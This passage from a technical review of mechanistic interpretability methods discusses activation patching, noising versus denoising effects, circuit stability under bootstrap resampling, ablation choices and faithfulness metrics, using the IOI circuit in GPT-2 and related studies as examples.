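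The correlation was 0.996 on a subject-verb agreement task, where the counterfactual prompt changes one word from singular to plural or vice versa. On IOI, it was 0.919 when the counterfactual prompt only swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used three new names. It was 0.603 on a gender bias task and 0.513 on a task that requires a later year than the one in the prompt. Agreement was sometimes even lower in larger models, with correlations of 0.15 for IOI with new names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the year task in GPT-2 XL.

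Using similar prompts can hide heads that matter. With swapped names, the rankings nearly agree, but all four induction heads drop out of the top 26 by NIE. Induction head 5.5 ranks second when the prompt uses three new names instead. The swapped prompt still repeats a name, so there is less difference for heads that detect repetition to pick up.

Researchers also test circuit-finding methods on small transformers that a program called Tracr compiles from code, because the correct circuit is known. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component and input pair they tested. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so the components' contributions mostly add. A method could therefore do well on these models and still fail to handle the interactions in GPT-2.

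### What happens in the IOI circuit

For head 9.9, the interaction is −2.281, which is the whole gap between its denoising and noising scores.

The table shows the averages over 1,000 prompt pairs for ten of the circuit's 26 heads, with their ranks among all 144 heads. Rank 1 is the largest positive effect and rank 144 is the most negative. Some rows differ by 0.001 from the exact sum because of rounding.

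| Head | Group | PIE | Interaction | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | +0.821 | −0.443 | +0.378 | 3 | 10 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | +0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
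| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | +0.001 | +0.451 | +0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

The most striking case is head 9.6, which has the second-largest PIE, but replacing its output in a clean run increases the model's confidence in the right name. Keeping only the heads with the largest positive noising effects would exclude it, although its noising effect ranks ninth by absolute value.

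Noising also underrates the four backup heads that behave most like name movers. They rank between 4th and 12th by PIE but between 15th and 128th by NIE. Denoising instead underrates the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads. All nine rank in the top 26 by NIE, but only one of them, head 5.5, does by PIE. These heads signal that a name has occurred before, but the three-name prompt has no repeated name. It also contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so steering the name movers' attention can hardly raise one above the other.

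Denoising measures a head's effect in a particular context, a run on the counterfactual prompt. The PIE, which Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe as the effect that flows only through the component, is therefore not the head's true contribution with a contaminating interaction removed. The noising effect includes the interaction because it measures what the working model would lose, which depends on what the rest of the model can do. Either effect can be called a biased estimate of the other only after a researcher has said which one the claim is about.

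Vaidvanathan and colleagues don't recommend removing the interaction. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who argue in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that the interaction, which statisticians often treat as a nuisance, can carry clinical and biological information. In the IOI circuit, the sign of the interaction roughly separates the groups of heads. All three name movers have negative interactions, while the S-inhibition, duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads have positive ones. This is encouraging, but Wang and colleagues had already worked out the groups by other means, and it's less clear that someone could find them from interactions alone in an unfamiliar model. The averages also leave out a lot of variation. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the PIE across prompt pairs is larger than its average.

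### Replacing several heads at once

Replacing all 144 heads' outputs with their values from the three-name prompt lowers the logit difference by 3.68 on average, while replacing only the 26 heads in the circuit lowers it by 4.75. Replacing all the heads had the smaller effect in 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

The 118 heads outside the circuit explain this. When the circuit is intact, replacing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help the model. When the circuit's heads have already been replaced, replacing the other 118 raises the logit difference by 1.08, so they favor the wrong name. Their contribution therefore changes from 1.44 to −1.08, a cross-interaction of −2.52 between the circuit and the other heads. A faithfulness test measures only the 1.44, because it always keeps the circuit intact.

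For two sets of components, A and B, the general rule is

effect of replacing both = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + cross-interaction(A, B)

In the OR model, replacing either head alone has no effect and replacing both has an effect of 1, so the cross-interaction is +1. In the AND model, replacing either head alone has an effect of 1, and so does replacing both, so the cross-interaction is −1. With more components, every pair, triple and larger subset has its own interaction term. For 26 heads that makes more than 67 million terms, and a researcher can't work out any of them from the 26 individual scores.

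The same problem appears in the year task. Replacing one early MLP layer in GPT-2 small lowers the score by 0.374, and replacing the next layer alone lowers it by 0.517, for a sum of 0.891. Replacing both lowers it by 1.107, because the layers' functions overlap and each matters more when the other is missing.

A head's own interaction also doesn't reveal which other heads it interacts with. When the name movers are replaced, the noising effect barely changes for three of the four backup heads that resemble them, even though all four have negative interactions, as in the OR model. The effect of head 10.2, whose own interaction is only −0.07, rises from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2 goes from hurting the model by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. Vaidvanathan and colleagues had to replace the name movers and each backup head together to find this out.

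### Many circuits in one small network

Even knowing the result of every intervention may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first looked for circuits by running every possible subnetwork with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fitted the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 readings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

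Méloux and colleagues also started from algorithms. One algorithm for XOR checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether the inputs are not both 1, then requires both conditions. Another checks for "A but not B" and for "B but not A", then accepts either. The two algorithms always give the same answer but compute different intermediate values. If both inputs are 1, for example, the first check in the first algorithm is true, while both checks in the second are false. Méloux and colleagues looked for neurons that could carry these intermediate variables and tested them with interchange interventions. They found 159 alignments with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

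As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had only one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

Some of this multiplicity is probably harmless. Adding a neuron that doesn't affect the answer to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit, so the 85 circuits need not be 85 substantially different accounts. The alignments are harder to dismiss because two algorithms with different intermediate steps both pass the strictest version of the test.

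It is also unclear how far the result extends to language models. The largest network in the study classified handwritten zeros and ones, and the researchers could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network must have at least 3,209. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large transformers may behave differently, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears with scale needs to show that. The 13-head and 26-head IOI circuits, which both passed Wang and colleagues' faithfulness test, suggest that the problem doesn't disappear entirely.

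A researcher can still establish that a particular subnetwork computes XOR by running it on its own. But the tests don't identify a unique subnetwork or algorithm as the one the network uses. Méloux and colleagues note that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network's behaviour, and suggest that researchers state such practical goals explicitly.

### Any algorithm, with a flexible enough map

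In the XOR study, each variable had to correspond to particular neurons. The proof by Sutter and colleagues that unrestricted maps can align any network with any algorithm doesn't need that. It rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
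- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption lets a map compute each variable's value from the activations. The third lets it convert the result of a swap back into activations that produce the answer the algorithm requires, so the map can carry out the algorithm itself. Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores numerical rounding. The third can fail in theory, though they think it usually holds in practice.

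The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each map was an invertible neural network with up to eight layers. Their algorithm for IOI has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA.

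The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task only around training step 3,000, yet the eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly at every stage. Linear maps scored well only later, improving roughly as the model's own performance did.

When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. This suggests that the map had learned facts about particular names rather than a general relationship between the network and the algorithm. A claim that a network implements an algorithm should therefore specify both the kind of map and the new inputs on which the alignment has to work. Even then, the alignment may not be unique, since the XOR network had many perfect alignments without such a flexible map.

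### Can one compute the counterfactual for a single prompt?

Two of the papers seem to disagree about a more basic question, which is what patching can establish about a single run. Joshi and colleagues say that patching provides interventional evidence, and that a counterfactual claim about one particular run requires more. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard say that a component's effect is identifiable for a fixed prompt and a fixed counterfactual prompt, and that running the network gives its exact value.

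Joshi and colleagues consider a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have answered if its layer-5 activations had been the ones it has for "The Colosseum is in". They argue that patching performs only the middle step of Pearl's method, changing the activations, because it lacks a structural model, meaning an account of how the variables produce one another.

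Méloux and colleagues fix the weights, both prompts, the choice of component and the output measure, then replace the component's value and recompute everything after it. If the output is a set of logits, nothing in this procedure is random, so there are no unknown background factors to infer, and the network's own code serves as the structural model. Méloux and colleagues seem to be right for this question.

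Part of the disagreement may come from applying to models a caution that makes sense for patients. To estimate natural effects in people, researchers usually assume that a patient's outcome under one exposure is independent of her mediator's value under the other, given what they have measured about her. Nabi and Benkeser call this the most controversial of the standard assumptions, and no data can test it because nobody can observe the same patient under both exposures at once. An interpretability researcher doesn't need the assumption, because patching runs the model on one input with the mediator's value from another, and the researcher can observe the outcome directly.

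Randomness makes the distinction between interventions and counterfactuals matter again. In an invented example, a model draws a random number between 0 and 1 and refuses a harmful request if the number is below 0.4, so it refuses 40% of the time. A patch raises the threshold to 0.7, so new runs with the patch refuse 70% of the time. Now suppose the unpatched model complied on one occasion. The random number must have been between 0.4 and 1, and the patched model would have refused only if it was below 0.7, so the chance that the patch would have prevented that act of compliance is 50%. An experimenter who had saved the random number could rerun the patched model with it and find out whether the model would have refused.

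Méloux and colleagues define the usual target of circuit discovery as the expected score over a distribution of prompt pairs. Researchers have to estimate that expectation from a sample, and the exact scores vary considerably from one pair to the next.

Joshi and colleagues' warning matters most when the question is about a concept. Replacing the Eiffel Tower's layer-5 activations with the Colosseum's changes everything that distinguishes the two prompts in that layer, which may include the landmark's age and shape as well as its location. The patched run shows exactly what the model would answer with those activations, but not what it would answer if only the location had changed. The second answer depends on which part of the activations represents location and what should stay the same when location changes.

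## Experiments that vary the prompts, the replacement and the summary

When two analyses of the same model produce different circuits, the researchers may have estimated different quantities, or the same quantity imprecisely. If their results would still differ with unlimited prompts and computing time, they have different estimands. Otherwise the disagreement comes from the estimator.

| What researchers vary | What changes | Can the difference survive unlimited prompts and computing time? |
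|---|---|---|
| The sample of prompts from a fixed distribution | The estimate | No |
| A fast approximation or the exact intervention | The estimator | No, because both teams could run the exact intervention |
| The kind of prompt | The estimand (population) | Yes |
| What replaces a component's output | The estimand (treatment) | Yes |
| Mean or median across prompts | The estimand (summary measure) | Yes |

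### Redrawing the prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux and colleagues measured how much a circuit depends on the sample of prompts. The tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement, and Greater-Than, where the model should complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B, and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B.

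The circuits consist of edges, each of which carries one component's output to a later component's input. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. A discovery method scores every edge on many pairs of clean and counterfactual prompts, combines the scores across pairs, and keeps the edges that pass a cut-off.

An exact score requires patching each edge separately. This is slow, so Méloux and colleagues did it only for GPT-2 small on IOI and Greater-Than. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean. They also tried edge attribution patching, a fast approximation that multiplies the difference between the edge's clean and counterfactual values by the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change. With this method, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

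Neither figure is the uncertainty of the average effect. Suppose an edge's exact effect averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Over 100 prompts, the standard error of the average is 0.10 ÷ √100 = 0.01, so the average is fairly precise. More prompts would make it more precise but leave the spread of 0.10 unchanged, because the edge matters more on some prompts than on others. When Méloux and colleagues call an edge's effect "a volatile random variable", they are describing how it varies across the population of prompts, and noise is only part of the problem.

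Small errors in the averages can still change a circuit a lot. If the cut-off is 0.100, the circuit includes an edge that averages 0.101 and excludes one that averages 0.099, but a slightly different sample can swap them. Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to see how often this happens. They drew 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, with replacement, so each dataset repeats some prompts and omits others. They reran the whole discovery process on each one using EAP-IG, a refined approximation that averages the gradient at several points between the two prompts.

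They compared the resulting circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If one circuit has edges a, b, c and d and another has b, c, d and e, they share three of the five edges, so the index is 0.6. Identical circuits score 1 and circuits that share no edges score 0.

They also made circuits from newly generated datasets for the same tasks and from paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average index between pairs of circuits.

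| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
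| Agreement, Llama-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

For two circuits of 20 edges each, an index of 0.561 means they share about 14 edges, and 0.79 means about 18. The averages at the bottom aren't quite comparable, because GPT-2 small's perfect score on agreement comes from a single-edge circuit and the paraphrase column omits the agreement task. Across the five rows with all three tests, the averages are 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases.

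New datasets change the circuit less than resamples of the old one. This is odd, because a bootstrap resample is meant to imitate the variation between fresh samples of the same size, so the two columns should be similar. Méloux and colleagues take the gap to mean that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than individual edges are to sampling noise. A simpler explanation is that the datasets differed in size or in some other way. For the Llama model on IOI, the bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for the circuits from new datasets, a difference that resampling alone would hardly cause.

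These error rates also affect how to interpret the bootstrap result. Averaged over all tasks and models, the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model on 44% of prompts. Many were therefore poor circuits, and a circuit that gets two-thirds of the answers wrong would not be published. But better circuits were also unstable. On Greater-Than, the Llama circuits disagreed with the model on only 21% of prompts, yet their overlap was just 0.42. Among circuits that have more than one edge and mostly work, GPT-2 small's on IOI did best, with an error of 11% and an overlap of 0.67. Méloux and colleagues write in their plain-language summary that circuits "changed dramatically" in almost every case, which fits the Llama bootstrap results on IOI and Greater-Than better than it fits GPT-2 small.

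Changing the kind of prompt can also change a circuit's score, and collecting more data won't remove that difference. Miller and colleagues found that Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit was consistently more faithful on sentences that name the repeated person first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John...") than on sentences that name that person second ("When Mary and John went to the store, John..."). An average over both kinds depends on the proportion of each in the dataset, so that proportion is part of the estimand.

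### A guarantee against small edits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address sampling noise by keeping only the parts of a circuit that survive it. Their method works with any discovery algorithm:

1. Delete each prompt from the dataset at random with a fixed probability, and repeat this to make 1,000 smaller datasets.
2. Run the discovery algorithm on each one.
3. Keep a component or edge if the algorithm includes it in more than a set share of the runs, such as 95%, and exclude it if the algorithm leaves it out that often.
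4. Abstain on everything else, which also keeps it out of the final circuit.

They prove that the decisions to keep or exclude an edge hold, with 99.9% confidence, for every dataset within r edits of the original, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one prompt. Suppose the deletion probability is 60% and someone replaces one prompt. That prompt is missing from 60% of the smaller datasets, so replacing it can change the result in at most the other 40%. An edge that the algorithm included more than 95% of the time would therefore still be included more than 55% of the time, which is a majority.

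With two edits, the share of smaller datasets that omit both prompts falls to 36%, so the majority is no longer guaranteed. In general, the guarantee covers up to r = log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log(p) edits, rounded down, where τ is the required share and p is the deletion probability. The settings above, which are the defaults for the paper's image models, give r = 1. Anani and colleagues report guarantees for up to 59 edits, but by their formula this requires deleting about 99% of the prompts to make each smaller dataset, so the original dataset has to be large.

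When applied to EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, the method matched the accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG with fewer edges. On IOI, the certified circuit used 12.9% of the model's edges, compared with 30.0% for ordinary EAP-IG, and on Greater-Than it used 1.0%, compared with 4.0%. This is an improvement for a researcher who wants a compact circuit that doesn't depend on a few prompts.

The guarantee covers only edits to the prompts and assumes the same discovery algorithm, replacement and outcome measure throughout. A different replacement could give a different circuit with an equally good certificate. An algorithm that ignored the prompts and always returned the same ten edges would also receive a certificate. The certificate addresses one source of error in the estimator and leaves the choice of estimand to the researcher.

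### Noise or another name

The replacement has been a known source of disagreement since at least 2023. To find out where a model recalls that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, researchers first remove the landmark from the prompt. They can add random noise to the numbers that encode "Eiffel Tower", or swap in another landmark, such as the Colosseum. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared the two methods in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts, restoring the clean outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time.

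The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with swapped landmarks. The clear peak fits an earlier claim that early and middle MLP layers recall facts. Noise gave peaks two to five times as high as swapped landmarks did, across various numbers of neighbouring layers.

The choice also affected which heads Zhang and Nanda found on IOI. They altered the second "John" in 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's. When they measured effects on the probability of the right name, they detected one of the three name movers and three of the four S-inhibition heads by swapping the name, but no name movers and two S-inhibition heads by using noise. With noise, head 0.10 also had a negative effect, even though it helps with the task.

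The choice of which names to replace made an even bigger difference. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the first "John" and "Mary" instead of the second "John", almost every version of the method found all three name movers. This makes sense because replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes which name repeats, while replacing the first two names changes the names a name mover would copy. The two experiments therefore have different treatments and answer different questions about the same heads.

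Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens where possible, partly because noise may put the network in states that did not occur in training. Later benchmarks have mostly done so. When Méloux and colleagues found circuits in GPT-2 small at nine noise levels, from 0.01 to 5, the set of important edges shifted as the noise increased. The overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its average, at a noise level of about 0.2.

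They point out that raising the noise level changes the question from "which edges respond to a small disturbance?" to "which edges respond to a large one?" The noise level is like the dose in a drug trial, so "we added noise" is as incomplete as "we gave the drug". They suggest reporting results over a range of levels. Some of the variation at any one level would still be a problem for the estimator, because they drew the noise at random.

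### From 87% to less than zero

Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with other reasonable ablations and got scores above 100% and below 0%. A score above 100% means that the circuit's logit difference in favor of the right name is larger than the full model's, and a negative score means that the circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit.

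Three of their changes each had a consistent effect on the score. It rose when they ablated the connections outside the circuit instead of the whole outputs of heads outside it. It fell when they replaced outputs with those from individual three-name prompts instead of an average over such prompts, and when they ablated at every token position instead of only at positions where the circuit gives a head no role. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' proposal, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%.

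An estimator can also introduce error within a single experiment. Wang and colleagues calculated each average from about seven three-name prompts per template. Miller and colleagues found that the score rises steadily as the number of prompts increases. If the intended replacement is the average over all possible three-name prompts, a small set gives only a rough estimate of it, and here the error lowers the circuit's score.

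Even a perfect estimator can't settle the other choices, as a toy model shows. A transformer compiled with Tracr calculates what fraction of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which the computation needs. Setting the connection's value to zero destroys the positions, and the model fails. Using its value from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same on every prompt. The connection is therefore part of the correct circuit if the replacement is zero, but not if it is the value from another prompt.

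Earlier researchers had tested three automatic discovery methods on this model and on another compiled model that reverses a sequence. The methods used replacements from other prompts, while the answer key listed the connections that matter under zeroing, so the two had different estimands. None recovered the whole circuit. When Miller and colleagues used an answer key that matched the replacement, all three methods recovered it perfectly, so the earlier failure came from the mismatch rather than from the estimators.

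### Choosing the least harmful replacement

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, first ask how well the model could do at best on a task without a given component. They then derive the replacement from that question, much as the clinical trial framework recommends.

Replacing a component's output can worsen the model's predictions in two ways. It deletes information, such as "Mary" in the IOI task, and it can also insert false information, such as "Gary" if the replacement comes from the Gary-and-Nora prompt. Li and Janson call the second effect spoofing. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they replace the output with one constant for all prompts and use training to find the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest to the original's.

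A replacement that carries no information about the current prompt can't give a lower expected loss than the best constant. Such a replacement is either a constant or a random choice among constants. The expected loss from a random choice is an average of the expected losses from those constants, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them.

For the median component of GPT-2 small on IOI, optimal ablation caused 11.1% as much loss as zeroing the output, 33.0% as much as replacing it with its average, and 17.7% as much as replacing it with the output on another random prompt. Li and Janson conclude that most of the loss in the older methods comes from spoofing.

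The replacement also changed how close Wang and colleagues' hand-made circuit came to the best circuits Li and Janson could find. With optimal ablation, the best circuit they found of the same size had a loss 29% lower than the hand-made circuit's. With each of the other replacements, they found smaller circuits whose loss was 84–85% lower.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) later compared circuits found with optimal ablation and with other replacements in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. Circuits from optimal ablation did about as well as those from average outputs, and worse than those from counterfactual prompts. This is weak evidence against optimal ablation, because Mueller and colleagues trained each constant once in advance to save computing time, whereas Li and Janson train the constants together with the circuit. Mueller and colleagues also evaluated all the circuits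 with counterfactual prompts, which they acknowledge favours circuits found the same way.

Researchers have good reason to use optimal ablation if they want to know what the model could do without a head. But to find out how much the head contributes to telling "Mary" from "Gary", they need a counterfactual prompt, even if another replacement gives a lower loss.

### When several settings change together

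Méloux and colleagues also compared circuits from seven combinations of settings on the same data, measuring each circuit's overlap with the most central one. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the lowest overlap was 0.086 on Greater-Than and 0.071 on IOI. Given the circuit sizes, these values correspond to three shared edges out of 35 and one out of 14.

These results don't separate disagreement caused by different estimands from disagreement caused by estimation error. In the Greater-Than comparison, the two settings combined scores across prompts differently and used different replacements, so their estimands differed. In the IOI comparison, the settings also combined scores differently, and they used different gradient approximations of the same effect. Measuring how much of the IOI disagreement is estimation error would require a comparison that changes only the approximation.

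The IOI circuits also seem to have captured little of what the full model does. One with three edges and one with twelve each disagreed with it on 69% of prompts. In GPT-2 small, the IOI circuits disagreed with the model on 10–14% of prompts. Five of the six other settings there produced circuits with an overlap of 0.39 or more with the central circuit, and two of these matched it exactly. The sixth produced a five-edge circuit with an overlap of 0.042 and about the same error as the others.

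### What an average leaves out

A circuit can be faithful on average but not on individual prompts. Miller and colleagues calculated the IOI circuit's score for each prompt and found that the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. A few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent, on prompts where the model's own logit difference is close to zero. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before dividing, and reversing that order gave a substantially higher score for the same circuit.

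A discovery method that relies on mean effects may drop a head that determines the answer on only a few prompts. In an invented example, removing head P lowers the logit difference by 0.25 on every prompt, while removing head Q lowers it by 2 on a tenth of prompts and has no effect on the rest. Q's mean effect is therefore 0.2, which is smaller than P's.

| | Head P | Head Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mean effect | 0.25 | 0.20 |
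| Median effect | 0.25 | 0 |
| Share of prompts with an effect above 1 | 0% | 10% |
| Standard deviation across prompts | 0 | 0.6 |

A method that keeps heads with a mean effect above 0.22 would keep P and drop Q. A method that uses the median would also miss Q, because Q's median effect is zero. Q's mean effect is also harder to estimate, because a sample of 20 prompts has a 12% chance of including none of the kind Q affects, and the sample mean would then be exactly zero. The standard deviation for Q is three times its mean, which suggests that the researcher should report two kinds of prompt separately.

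The outcome measure can also cause an experiment to miss a head. On Zhang and Nanda's swapped-name prompts, the model gave the right name an average probability of only 0.03. A head that works against the right name could lower this by at most 0.03, and their cut-off for detecting a negative effect was −0.027. Negative name mover 11.10 scored −0.022, so they missed it using probability but found it using the logit difference, which has no lower limit.

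### Better than the model, or the same as the model

In the MIB benchmark, the empty circuit, with every component ablated, has a faithfulness of 0 and the full model has a faithfulness of 1:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit. A circuit can score above 1 if it omits components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit that handles one type of ambiguous sentence. One could regard this circuit as excellent for the task or as a bad description of the model.

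Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers have used "faithfulness" for both purposes, and they define a separate score for each. Both scores use circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, so neither depends on where a researcher sets the cut-off. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, so higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, so lower is better.

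Suppose three methods find circuits with the same faithfulness at nearly every size.

| Invented method | Faithfulness | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

By CPR, B is the best method and C the worst. By CMD, A is the best and B the worst.

The same kind of reversal occurs in the benchmark's multiple-choice results for Gemma-2, a two-billion-parameter model. NAP-IG, which scores individual neurons, has the highest CPR, 2.03, but its CMD is 0.23. A version of EAP-IG has a lower CPR, 1.55, but the best CMD, 0.02. The difference here comes from the circuits as well as the formulas, because each method submits different circuits for the two measures. Mueller and colleagues build the circuits for CPR from the components with the highest scores, and those for CMD from the components with the largest scores, positive or negative,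 so that harmful components can be included.

A claim that a circuit explains the model's behaviour, including its mistakes, needs a metric like CMD, while CPR suits a claim that certain components help the model perform the task. EAP-IG did best on both metrics on average, so the choice of metric doesn't always change which method does best.

More accurate scores for individual edges didn't guarantee better circuits either. For IOI in a small Qwen model, exact patching of each edge had a CMD of 0.49, compared with 0.01 for one version of EAP-IG (lower is better). Exact patching used fewer prompts because it is slow, which may explain some of the gap. But it also has a different estimand from the benchmark, because it estimates the effect of removing one edge at a time, while the benchmark removes many together.

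### Testing circuits against strict standards

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replace the single faithfulness score with three strict statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better than the other. The test allows anything between 40% and 60%.
- Independence: after removing the circuit, the rest of the model's performance on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's.
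- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

They ran three tests on six published circuits. The two circuits from compiled Tracr models passed all three. A circuit for continuing repeated text, in a small transformer, passed the independence and minimality tests. A circuit for completing Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small failed all three.

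Shi and colleagues found that the Greater-Than and IOI circuits were not minimal. They could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges, and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. But both circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing up to 90% of the model's edges.

The equivalence test's summary measure is how often the circuit does better than the model, which can give a very different result from an average score. If a circuit's logit difference is 0.01 below the model's on every prompt, the circuit never does better and fails. If it is 5 above on half the prompts and 5 below on the other half, the circuit passes. Most researchers would prefer the first circuit, so failing this test isn't necessarily a serious fault.

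A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data don't show a violation, so with few enough prompts, almost any circuit would pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their tests miss a real violation. A stronger test would assume that the circuit is not equivalent to the model unless the data show that the difference is small.

The choice of replacement values affected these tests too. When Shi and colleagues took the values from counterfactual prompts, ablating the entire model did less damage on IOI and Greater-Than than ablating only the circuit. This strange result disappeared when they used zeros instead.

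### Is 0.8 enough overlap?

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index between at least 100 bootstrap circuits is above 0.8. They describe the threshold as tentative and want the field to discuss it. Their bootstrap experiment covered eight combinations of task and model, and only the one-edge agreement circuit would meet it.

The routine check is a good idea because it takes only computing time and would reveal circuits that depend on a few prompts. The fixed threshold is harder to defend because the index depends on the size of the circuit. Two circuits of ten edges pass if they share nine (9 ÷ 11 = 0.82) and fail if they share eight (8 ÷ 12 = 0.67). Two random circuits that each contain 90% of the model's edges have an expected overlap of about 0.81 ÷ 0.99 = 0.82, so they would pass despite containing no information about the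 task. It would be fairer to compare the overlap with that expected from random circuits of the same size.

The index also counts every edge equally, so losing the most important edge would lower a circuit's score as much as losing a barely relevant one. Méloux and colleagues mention that a weighted measure might reveal a stable core with a changing periphery.

Even complete overlap does not show that a circuit is right, because a gradient approximation can return the same wrong edges on every resample. Low overlap is compatible with the model having a definite mechanism, since several different circuits may reproduce its behaviour equally well. Varying the replacement can show that a result depends on it, but the appropriate replacement depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

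Reporting how often each edge appears would be more informative than reporting one average. Méloux and colleagues did this for 330 Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small, varying the data and several settings together. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and about half of those appeared in at least a tenth of the circuits. A handful appeared in more than 80%, including the edge from head 9.9 to the output, which appeared in 84%. A researcher could make a fairly safe claim about that edge on this task, and would have reason to leave most other edges out of the claim.

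## When the model compensates or leaves its normal range after an intervention

Removing head 9.9 from a clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, partly because later heads change what they do once its output is gone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues include that response in the head's interaction effect. A similar problem arises in a clinical trial when a patient starts rescue medication. The ICH addendum calls this an intercurrent event because it changes what the outcome means. By analogy, three things that can accompany a patch might count as intercurrent events in a network: later components may compensate, the patched activations may be a combination that no prompt produces, or the output may no longer be a possible answer.

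### How much later layers repair

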